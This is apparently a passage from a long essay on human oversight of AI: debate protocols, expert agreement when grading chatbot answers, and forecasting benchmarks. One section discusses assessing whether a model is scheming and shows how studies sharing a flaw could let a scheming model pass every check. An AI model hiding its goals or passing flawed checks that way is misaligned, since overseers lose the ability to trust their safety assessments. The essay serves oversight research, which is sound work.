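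*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In its example, the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers qualify. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't qualify. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of catching her. If Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, a single mistake would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

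If each paper's correctness depends on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, Bob's chance of catching a lie falls to about one in 64. That is still much better than searching nearly a million claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. All earlier theory of debate treated it that way, and they conclude that further progress will require relaxing this assumption, though they don't know how. The classical way to relax it would mean reading the code that implements human judgment, which they consider implausible.

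### Parts that are still judgments

The most direct challenge to the oracle comes from Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, who co-wrote the original proposal for debate. They ask whether AI systems could take over research on making AI safe. Such research would have to end in an overall estimate of how likely a new model is to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. They doubt that debate or similar methods can yet check such an estimate.

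One of their objections is that when people break up a fuzzy task, some of the parts are fuzzy too. To assess a new model, for example, someone has to decide how relevant an experiment on a different model is. If she misjudges this, every assessment that relies on the experiment is in doubt. Existing protocols assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about a part as well as the whole. A debate about the knee operation could easily narrow to whether this patient is similar enough to the people in the Finnish trial, and specialists disagree about that too.

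Their other objection concerns combining the parts. In the prime-counting debate, this takes only addition. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and their errors tend to be correlated. The AI agents that did the studies may share training data and weights, the human reviewers may share biases, and the studies may share methods. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail at once. Irving and colleagues raised a milder version of this worry in 2018. They thought debate could combine several lines of evidence when the combination was as simple as addition, but weren't sure it would work in general.

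### Ten clean studies

Bowkis and colleagues don't put numbers on their ten papers, but invented numbers can show how much is at stake. Suppose researchers start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a model is scheming, and they run ten studies. Each study has a 90 percent chance of coming out clean if the model isn't scheming and a 30 percent chance if it is. All ten come out clean.

If the studies are independent, each clean result divides the odds of scheming by three. The odds start at 1 to 4 and end at 1 to about 236,000, which is a risk of about 4 in a million.

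Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the studies share a flaw that makes all ten come out clean whether or not the model is scheming. A scheming model would then pass all ten about 10 percent of the time, nearly always because of the flaw, and a model that isn't scheming would pass all ten about 41 percent of the time. The clean results therefore multiply the odds of scheming by 10/41, which puts the risk at about 6 percent. That is more than ten thousand times higher than before, even though the studies' results are the same.

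| Studies, all clean | Risk if independent | Risk with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 4 in a million | 5.7% |
| 20 | 7 in 100 billion | 10.7% |

If the studies might share a flaw, the risk falls until the fourth clean result, then rises again as more clean results of the same kind come in. Even a model that isn't scheming should fail about one sound study in ten, so twenty clean results in a row start to suggest that these studies can't detect anything.

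A debate about any one study probably won't reveal a shared flaw, because each study may meet every standard the judge knows. Bob can instead challenge the assumption that the studies are independent. The risk of scheming then depends on how likely a shared flaw is. If that chance is 1 percent, the risk is about 0.7 percent, and if it is 30 percent, the risk is about 12 percent. None of the ten studies measured that chance, so someone has to judge it, and combining the studies therefore raises the same problem as judging a single fuzzy claim.

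The dangerous shared flaws are those that judges miss every time. If judges would recognise a flaw, Bob could expose it under Li and colleagues' protocol by picking almost any affected paper, so it is much less of a threat.

Bowkis and colleagues consider having an AI select a few key papers. This would leave less to combine, but the result would depend entirely on the AI's judgment about which papers matter. They also mention a safety engineering technique in which analysts draw a network of how pieces of evidence depend on each other, which should help with the dependencies somebody has thought of.

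### Easier parts and better judges

Bowkis and colleagues partly answer their own objection about fuzzy parts. They say breaking up a task still helps as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. An example shows how much easier the parts may need to be. Suppose a judge is right 60 percent of the time about a whole question and 95 percent of the time about each of five parts, with independent errors, and that a true answer needs all five parts to hold. A dishonest Bob who knows the judge's weak spots can beat an honest Alice if the judge would get even one part wrong, so Alice wins only 77 percent of the time. That is still better than 60 percent. But if the judge is right 90 percent of the time about each part, Alice wins only 59 percent of the time, and breaking up the question has gained nothing.

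The other obvious remedy is better judging. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and training people to judge. They worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn more generally that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

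In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) also rely on majorities, but without the second AI. They show that a judge can verify a single AI's work with few human judgments if errors in a small fraction of those judgments would not change the result. To make a task robust to such errors, they suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that the judges share, but selecting less biased judges could, if they can be identified. Irving and colleagues cite research in which measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias. Psychologists can measure this bias because they can check whether an argument is logically valid, whatever people think of its conclusion. On a question with no such standard, a company would have to select judges by whether it agrees with them, which is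 how the runaway echo chamber Nguyen describes starts. Bowkis and colleagues recommend careful selection and training but don't expect these to be enough.

Irving (2025), in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to design debate rules that account for systematic human error. Bob may overrule the judge's answers on a small fraction of questions, say 1 percent. Alice then wins only if her argument would hold up with the judge wrong about any 1 percent of the questions.

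Irving points out that judges might be wrong about 1 percent of the questions people normally ask, while skilled debaters steer nearly every debate into that 1 percent. A commenter asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions where there are no true answers to compare with. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes get more accurate answers. Another was to raise the allowance until the system stops making progress on useful tasks and then lower it slightly, though this sets the allowance by what is practical rather than what is safe. For a recommendation, the larger team's answer would be another judgment, so it might be better informed but still not an independent check.

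### A fallible person with a list of checks

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc treat the person as a checker who sometimes makes mistakes, rather than as an oracle whose answers define the truth. The claim she checks is already true or false before she judges it.

Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers and a person wants to check the product. She can redo the whole multiplication, with many chances to make a mistake. Or she can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. With the error rates that Zhang and colleagues assume, five of these shorter checks keep the chance of accepting a wrong product below about 3 percent, compared with 6 percent for the full multiplication. But they also give her more chances to reject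 a correct product by mistake, so her guaranteed chance of accepting a correct one is about 91 percent, compared with 94 percent.

Small checks can therefore beat one large one even when the person doing them is unreliable. But someone has to know in advance how likely each check is to expose a false claim, and Zhang and colleagues leave out statements that have no definite truth value. If a chatbot claimed that none of forty cited studies found a benefit from surgery, a patient could use their method to test the claim by opening studies at random. The patient could not test the advice to put off the operation this way, because it has no such list of items to check.

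### Whose judgment the oracle stands for

The vacation debate is about an evaluative claim, but treating the judge as an oracle seems reasonable there because she is the one going on vacation. Once she knows about the passport, her preference for Bali comes close to making Bali the right answer. For the same reason, debate may suit personal advice if the person who wants the advice is the judge. In training, though, a contractor usually judges in her place, and his rulings don't define what is best for her.

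When a question concerns many people, it isn't clear whom the oracle should represent. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision and list "plural and contested values" separately from biased judgment. This distinction matters because a protocol that tolerates errors doesn't settle whose values should count. If 60 percent of raters approve of a policy, the caffeine protocol rewards Alice for predicting 60 percent. That figure is accurate as a poll, but we can't tell from it whether the other 40 percent are mistaken or want something different.

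Some of this research assumes that moral judgments can be wrong. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error in supervision. In 2018 Irving and colleagues asked whether debate could move people away from wrong moral views. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. To run that test on a moral question, experimenters would first have to agree on which answers are biased.

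## How far experts agree when they judge AI answers

Most theory of debate treats a human ruling as correct by definition, which makes sense only if different people would give much the same ruling. Researchers can test this by having several experts judge the same AI answers separately. In these tests, agreement seems to depend at least as much on whether the experts share a standard and have the same information as on how much the question involves values.

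### Correcting for chance

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent reviewers give the same verdict. The raw percentage can mislead, because two reviewers who approve nearly everything will usually agree even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond what chance would produce by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

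*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides figures for a worked example of kappa. In part of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical chatbots, physicians give yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer meets a written criterion. They said yes 77 percent of the time. Two physicians who said yes at random at that rate would both say yes in 59.3 percent of cases (0.77 × 0.77) and both say no in 5.3 percent (0.23 × 0.23), so they would agree in about 65 percent. The physicians actually agreed in 77.5 percent. Kappa is therefore (77.5 − 64.6) / (100 − 64.6), or about 0.36. If they had said yes only half the time, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.55.

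Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but works for any number of reviewers, allows for missing ratings and can count a small difference on a scale as less disagreement than a large one. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, with 0.667 as a tentative minimum. A value below zero means reviewers disagree more than chance would predict.

For numerical ratings, researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the things rated rather than from differences between raters. By a common convention, an ICC under 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. The ICC can be low even when raters give similar scores, because if all the answers are about equally good, there is little real variation to detect.

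Chance agreement also complicates the results of *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Experts from 44 occupations compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI models. A typical task would take a professional seven hours, and a single comparison took over an hour. Two experts agreed 71 percent of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly because graders are more likely to agree by chance when one side usually loses. If a model loses nine comparisons out of ten, two graders choosing at random in those proportions will agree 82 percent of the time.

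Patwardhan and colleagues don't correct their 71 percent agreement for chance. If people and models won equally often and there were no ties, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and 71 percent would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42. Kappa would be lower if one side won more often. The 0.42 estimate is close to the physicians' 0.36, even though the GDPval experts judged whole pieces of work, including style and relevance as well as accuracy.

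### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing an AI answer with one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases.

They first split the variation in the yes-or-no labels by source. Only 2.4 percent depended on which physician was voting, 15.8 percent depended on the criterion, and the remaining 81.8 percent was specific to the case. A mix of strict and lenient graders therefore wasn't the main problem, and discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

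Some of that 81.8 percent comes from real differences between answers, since some plainly meet a criterion and others plainly don't, and the rest is disagreement. The kappa of 0.36 allows a rough estimate of each part. It implies that about 36 percent of the variation is common to two physicians judging the same case. The criterion accounts for about 16 points of this, so the other 20 or so should be real differences between answers that both physicians recognise. That leaves roughly 60 points for disagreement about particular cases, which is still much more than any other source.

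Some of this disagreement may arise because individual physicians grade inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, so the HealthBench data don't show how much of it does. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who examined the same borderline samples twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative (evaluative). Physicians disagreed more about the more evaluative criteria, and a link this strong would rarely appear by chance (p = 0.005). But a statistical model that included evaluative wording, criterion length and answer length explained only about 1.2 percent of the disagreement.

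Sorting the criteria also took judgment, and the three AI models agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.43. One called 71 percent of the criteria evaluative, and another called 91 percent. Sorting mistakes would probably make the link look weaker than it is, and there were few factual criteria for comparison. But better sorting couldn't change the result much, because all the differences between the criteria account for only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

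Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the users' messages by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders split on 28.0 percent of cases when the message was ambiguous or left out relevant context, compared with 13.2 percent when there was no uncertainty, so missing or ambiguous information made the odds of a split 2.55 times as high. When the only uncertainty was that medicine has no clear answer, they split on 13.4 percent, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

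The sore knee example suggests how this could happen. Surgeons disagree about the operation, but two of them could still agree that a chatbot had described the evidence fairly. But if the patient hadn't said whether her knee locks, one grader might assume it does and the other that it doesn't, and they would then grade the same advice differently.

The uncertainty labels account for only about 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas don't report comparing messages judged on the same criteria. Physicians disagreed most about criteria for seeking context, on 30 percent of cases, so messages with missing context may show more disagreement because they were judged on those criteria more often.

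Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and to split on the ones in between, though the same votes were used to measure quality. Medical specialty made little difference. A program that tried to predict disputes from the text of the message, the answer and the criterion did no better than chance. An overseer therefore can't easily tell in advance which answers need a second opinion.

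### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, found less agreement and also asked the experts why. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their ratings together. They then rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health, using eight five-point scales with a description of each point. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales, which put agreement in the "poor" range on all eight.

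The ratings weren't wildly far apart, since on average they were about half a point from the mean of the three. The low ICC probably owes something to how similar many of the replies' scores were. But the differences were also consistent, and they were larger on dangerous subjects. The average deviation was 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. (Replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations were also at 0.60.)

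The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. Expert C gave 92 percent of the replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4. In an interview afterwards, C said a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

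People's explanations of their own ratings can be rationalisations, but C's explanation fits the ratings well. C said few of the replies contained such a reminder, which would explain the long run of 2s. A and C disagreed about whether a reply needed the reminder, though they would presumably have agreed about whether it contained one.

The interviews also showed broader differences. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and not try again. Expert C gave more weight to cultural context, because advice that suits one community may be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different clinical philosophies, each defensible. That seems right for the boundaries scale, but it is harder to be sure for the others, because each philosophy had only one psychiatrist,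 so we can't tell whether a difference comes from the philosophy or the person.

Individual graders mattered much more here than in HealthBench. One likely reason is that a HealthBench criterion sets part of the standard in advance, so the physician only has to answer a yes-or-no question. The psychiatrists' scales also had written descriptions, but these left room for A and C to require different things.

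### Factual and evaluative questions in the same study

Studies differ in their reviewers, scales and answers, so the fairest comparison is between questions that the same reviewers answered. Two more studies allow this comparison.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged whether AI models had answered exam-style questions correctly and how difficult each question was. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the evaluation company Forum AI, pairs of experts applied written standards to AI answers about the news. The table shows alpha for these two studies and the ICC for the psychiatrists, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

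| Study | More factual questions | More evaluative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp and colleagues | Is the answer correct? 0.60 | How difficult is the question? 0.21 |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | What type of source is this? 0.83; is the outlet state-controlled? 0.69 | Is the answer politically neutral? 0.72; which way does it lean? 0.65 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Is the reply correct? 0.20 | Does it show active listening? 0.30; does it set proper boundaries? 0.09 |

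The gap in the first row may show how much a reference answer helps, which would make it weaker evidence than it looks that facts are easier to agree on. When the physicians judged correctness, they had a reference answer on the screen and could abstain if they lacked the expertise. They had no such reference for difficulty, which probably also depends on a physician's own specialty.

In the news study, the experts agreed about neutrality roughly as well as they agreed about state control, though the figure for state control is imprecise because few of the outlets were state-controlled. They judged neutrality with a flowchart that already settled many of the disputable points. For example, if a user asks for a one-sided argument, an answer that provides one counts as neutral. Goldfarb and colleagues revise their standards when experts agree too little, so some of the agreement comes from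 those revisions.

Without the experts' standards, two AI coding agents had to devise their own ways of rating sources. Their verdicts on which sources were bad agreed with the experts' at kappas of only 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for an AI judge that used the experts' standards.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares experts' appraisals of 24 research papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. Three specialists appraised each paper. At least two of them gave the same answer to 92 percent of the multiple-choice items, but this is weak evidence of agreement because at least two of three people always give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Alpha was only 0.34. All three gave different answers to 7.7 percent of the multiple-choice items and 19.8 percent of the rating-scale items. One would expect more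 three-way splits on the rating scales if ratings are more a matter of judgment, but a scale also offers more ways to differ, and most of those splits were over neighbouring points.

When all three specialists gave different answers to a multiple-choice question, it usually called for judgment, such as whether a sample was large enough. The team had assumed one person could answer the simpler extraction questions, so we can't tell from the study whether experts would have agreed on those.

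### Disputed facts and agreed poetry

That assumption may be too optimistic, because experts can disagree even about whether an answer states a particular claim. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) evaluated their own company's search tool and asked three biomedical experts to make this judgment. The experts' agreement reached an alpha of 0.53, below the 0.80 that Dorm and Vesterbacka had decided beforehand was necessary.

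One claim in their answer key is that stroke risk rises in a graded way as patients become more frail. If an answer says that the frailest patients have the most strokes, one expert might accept this as the same claim, and another might object that it leaves out the patients in between. The experts agreed much more about sepsis (0.75) than about immunology (0.20), although the immunology figure is based on only 16 claims.

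Agreement was high when graders scored interpretations of poems, a task that seems far more subjective. In an experiment reported in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026), 400 people wrote short interpretations of three poems, some of them after seeing interpretations by an AI model. Two graders with English degrees trained together on pilot responses in two-hour sessions, then scored how insightful and well written the interpretations were. On a sample of 70 participants, their intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.76.

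The training was meant to produce agreement, so the figure shows that two people can learn to apply one standard, not that other readers of poetry would choose it. The participants were members of the public, so their responses probably varied a lot in quality, which also tends to raise the ICC.

Evaluative content seems to increase disagreement, but much of the effect is probably indirect, because evaluative questions are less likely to come with a shared standard and their answers more often depend on details about the person asking. Supplying a standard and the missing details can greatly reduce the disagreement. But somebody still has to choose the standard, and that choice can be just as evaluative as the original question. If Jafari and colleagues had written C's rule about reminders into their scale, the psychiatrists would probably have agreed much better about boundaries, but A would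 have been applying a rule that A thinks is wrong.

### Agreement is not accuracy

When two physicians disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them is wrong, so disagreeing on 22.5 percent of cases means that their average error rate is at least 11 percent. Their agreement on the other cases doesn't show that they were right. If they make errors independently and equally often, they would agree 77.5 percent of the time whether each was right in 87 percent of cases or only 13 percent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they could be wrong in every case where they agree. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus isn't objective truth, and that another equally qualified panel might have produced different labels.

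Experts can also disagree about questions that have definite answers, as forecasters do about long-run risks and psychiatrists do about whether a patient will attempt suicide. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance, and predictions that all psychiatrists agreed on might be no better. The dispute between A and C about reminders is different. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response," and it isn't clear what later event could show either A or C to be right.

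None of these studies can show whether reviewers are more likely to be right when they agree. Testing that would require an answer key the reviewers hadn't seen. Philipp and colleagues had reference answers, but the physicians could read them while grading.

### Averaging labels or keeping the disagreement

Companies that train or test a model usually want a single label for each answer, so when experts disagree, they usually take an average or a majority vote. This makes the labels more stable. Across all eight scales, the ICC was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three. By the standard formula for combining raters, the average of ten similar psychiatrists would reach about 0.79. A second panel of ten from the same profession would then give similar scores, but both panels could make the same mistakes.

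The average may also represent nobody's opinion. If A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, but neither thinks the reply is half adequate. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a policy choice, because it creates a compromise standard that no one explicitly chose.

They recommend asking experts to declare their approach before rating, then keeping the ratings from each approach separate. A crisis line could give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. This works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, where no one can know whether the next user is in danger or just curious. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review.

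Borgohain and Mariathas also want benchmarks to keep the full spread of labels, which would let researchers distinguish a model that was simply wrong from one that sided with a minority of physicians. This often isn't possible with HealthBench, because 94.1 percent of its cases have exactly two graders, and when two people disagree, neither is in the minority.

Adding a third expert can produce a majority, but not necessarily a more accurate verdict. Philipp and colleagues brought in another physician when the first two left an answer unresolved, and this settled 91.6 percent of those answers. But a third vote for "correct" or "incorrect" always breaks a tie, so the figure isn't evidence that the new majority was right. Goldfarb and colleagues have a senior expert settle disputes and refer deeper disagreements to a larger group. They accept that this discards possibly meaningful ambiguity,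 and plan to label some of it in future.

Keeping every label has a drawback too, because a lone dissenting vote looks the same whether it reflects a considered view or a moment's inattention. Having physicians grade some cases twice would help tell these apart, and Borgohain and Mariathas make this their first priority for further work. If a dispute comes from missing information, supplying that information is better than averaging the votes or preserving them. For the sore knee, this could mean telling both graders whether the knee locks before they judge the advice.

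## Forecasting as judgment that can be scored later

Later events can settle disagreements between forecasters, but no later event could settle the psychiatrists' disagreement about a chatbot's boundaries. In January, predicting whether a ceasefire will last until March takes judgment because there is nothing to look up, but by April the answer is known. Researchers can therefore collect forecasts from people or AI models while a question is still open and score them once the outcome is known.

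The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing experts' forecasts in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed about the basic course of the cold war, and wondered what "expert" could then mean. He collected verifiable predictions, waited, and reported in 2005 that the specialists had barely done better than random guessing. He later found a small group who did much better and called them superforecasters. Harford adds that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and that forecasts help to test the skill behind the justifications.

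### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8 squared). Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. If she believes the chance is 80 percent and says so, she can expect an average score of 0.16. If she claims to be certain, she scores 0 four times out of five and 1 the fifth time, which averages 0.20. Hedging at 60 percent also averages 0.20. A rater who prefers confident-sounding advice would still reward the exaggeration.

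A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but she gets a worse Brier score than a calibrated forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones.

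### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose one chatbot tells the woman with the sore knee that there is an 80 percent chance her knee will feel much the same in five years, and another says 60 percent. If it does feel the same, the first scores 0.04 and the second 0.16. But her knee was more likely than not to feel the same even if 60 percent was the better estimate, so this result is weak evidence about which chatbot to trust.

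To find out, someone has to compare the two on many questions, each time subtracting one chatbot's Brier score from the other's. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 0.15, and one chatbot is better by 0.02 on average. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent level of statistical significance, a researcher needs about (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² questions, or roughly 440. (The 2.8 comes from those two percentages.) At one resolved question a week, that takes about eight and a half years. A much worse chatbot would be easier to detect, since a gap of 0.10 takes only about 18 questions.

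The questions also have to be reasonably independent, which forecasts for 440 seats in one election wouldn't be.

The patient can't run this comparison on a single piece of advice. The company behind the chatbot could, if enough people with sore knees reported back after five years. By then, though, it would have replaced the model many times, and building skill takes much faster feedback. The score would also cover only the forecast, not the recommendation.

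### AI against the best human forecasters

*ForecastBench* introduced a benchmark that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted, so a model can't have seen them in training. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs it. The benchmark adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to an index on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50. When Harford wrote his column in September 2026, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary human forecasters 62.8. The gap between superforecasters and ordinary people is equivalent to about 0.04 on the Brier scale, so the difference of 0.02 in the example above would be valuable.

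In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its one-sided p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, but the institute says the data fit parity better than an AI lead.

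The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters made them in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its prompts. If the model was copying those prices, its forecasts reflected other people's judgment.

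A forecaster who is shown the market price can score well by repeating it. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compares 527 ForecastBench entries with the prices they had been shown on market questions. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 did worse than the price and none did demonstrably better. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the score for always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price. The two entries that came closest to demonstrably beating the price were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at it. Still, anyone who wants to measure an adviser's judgment should first work out what score the adviser could get by repeating what it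 was told.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the stale baseline by giving professionals and bots the same new questions. It used 99 questions in the spring of 2026. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals', so zero is a tie. The last column below shows the probability that bots with each average score would have given an event that happened, if the professionals had given it 70 percent.

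| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' forecast if professionals said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question in the summer. With a two-sided p-value of 0.935, the result was nearly a tie, though there could still be a real gap in either direction. In spring, Metaculus put the 95 percent interval at −4.87 to 2.37. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer.

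De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports a similar result from another competition, the summer Metaculus Cup, where AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

These results are useful for oversight mainly because nobody at Metaculus had to forecast better than the bots, or follow their reasoning, to find out how good they were. Knowing the outcomes also gave Metaculus a basis for choosing which bots to include in a team. A team of the ten best bots, chosen by their scores on other questions, nearly tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

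### What happens if, and what happens because

Most advice depends on conditional forecasts of what will happen if a person chooses a given option. Such a forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true because, as in the knee example, nobody sees how the rejected option would have worked out.

Forecasts about options people reject can't be scored, which can hide an adviser's mistakes. If a chatbot always warns against moving abroad and its users always stay home, only its forecasts about staying home can be checked. An overseer who looks only at those could find an excellent record and miss that the advice was bad.

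AI systems also seem to have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap when it tested models about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected gradual improvement. He says a benchmark to measure this properly was a few months away.

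A conditional forecast can be correct without showing what a choice would cause. Alexander's example is whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer could be yes because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already bad, in which case electing the Democrats does no harm. Similarly, patients who choose knee surgery may have worse knees to begin with, so a forecast that they will still be in pain in five years could be accurate even if the surgery caused none of it.

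One way to get from conditional forecasts to causal ones is to add conditions. A forecaster could compare Democratic and Republican wins only in cases that match on the prior state of the economy, whether the country was at war, and so on. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but not for an AI. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though no studies show how well it works. The method also depends on including every condition that matters, and somebody has to judge when the list is complete.

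Scoring a causal forecast directly requires a world that can be run twice. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight one another. They stop a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a written report on it. Then they copy the saved game, change one thing and play on. In one pilot they turned a civilization into a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to a treasury. The idea goes back at least to 2017, when IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, proposed scoring forecasts by rerunning AI-played games of Civilization.

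A longer version from November 2026 reports more results. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each of eight saved games 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happens gives its true probability, so a forecast can be scored against that probability instead of a single yes-or-no outcome. This removes much of the noise that made 440 questions necessary in the earlier example.

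For conditional forecasts, 24 AI models received one true fact about the later game and answered the same question again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the second forecast was no better than the first. No model beat a baseline that ignored the fact and used how often similar things happened in other games.

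That result is less bad than it sounds, because the models hadn't seen those other games and ran on the lowest reasoning settings available. No model beat the same kind of baseline on ordinary mid-range Freeciv questions either, so the experiment may mostly show that the models were bad at forecasting Freeciv.

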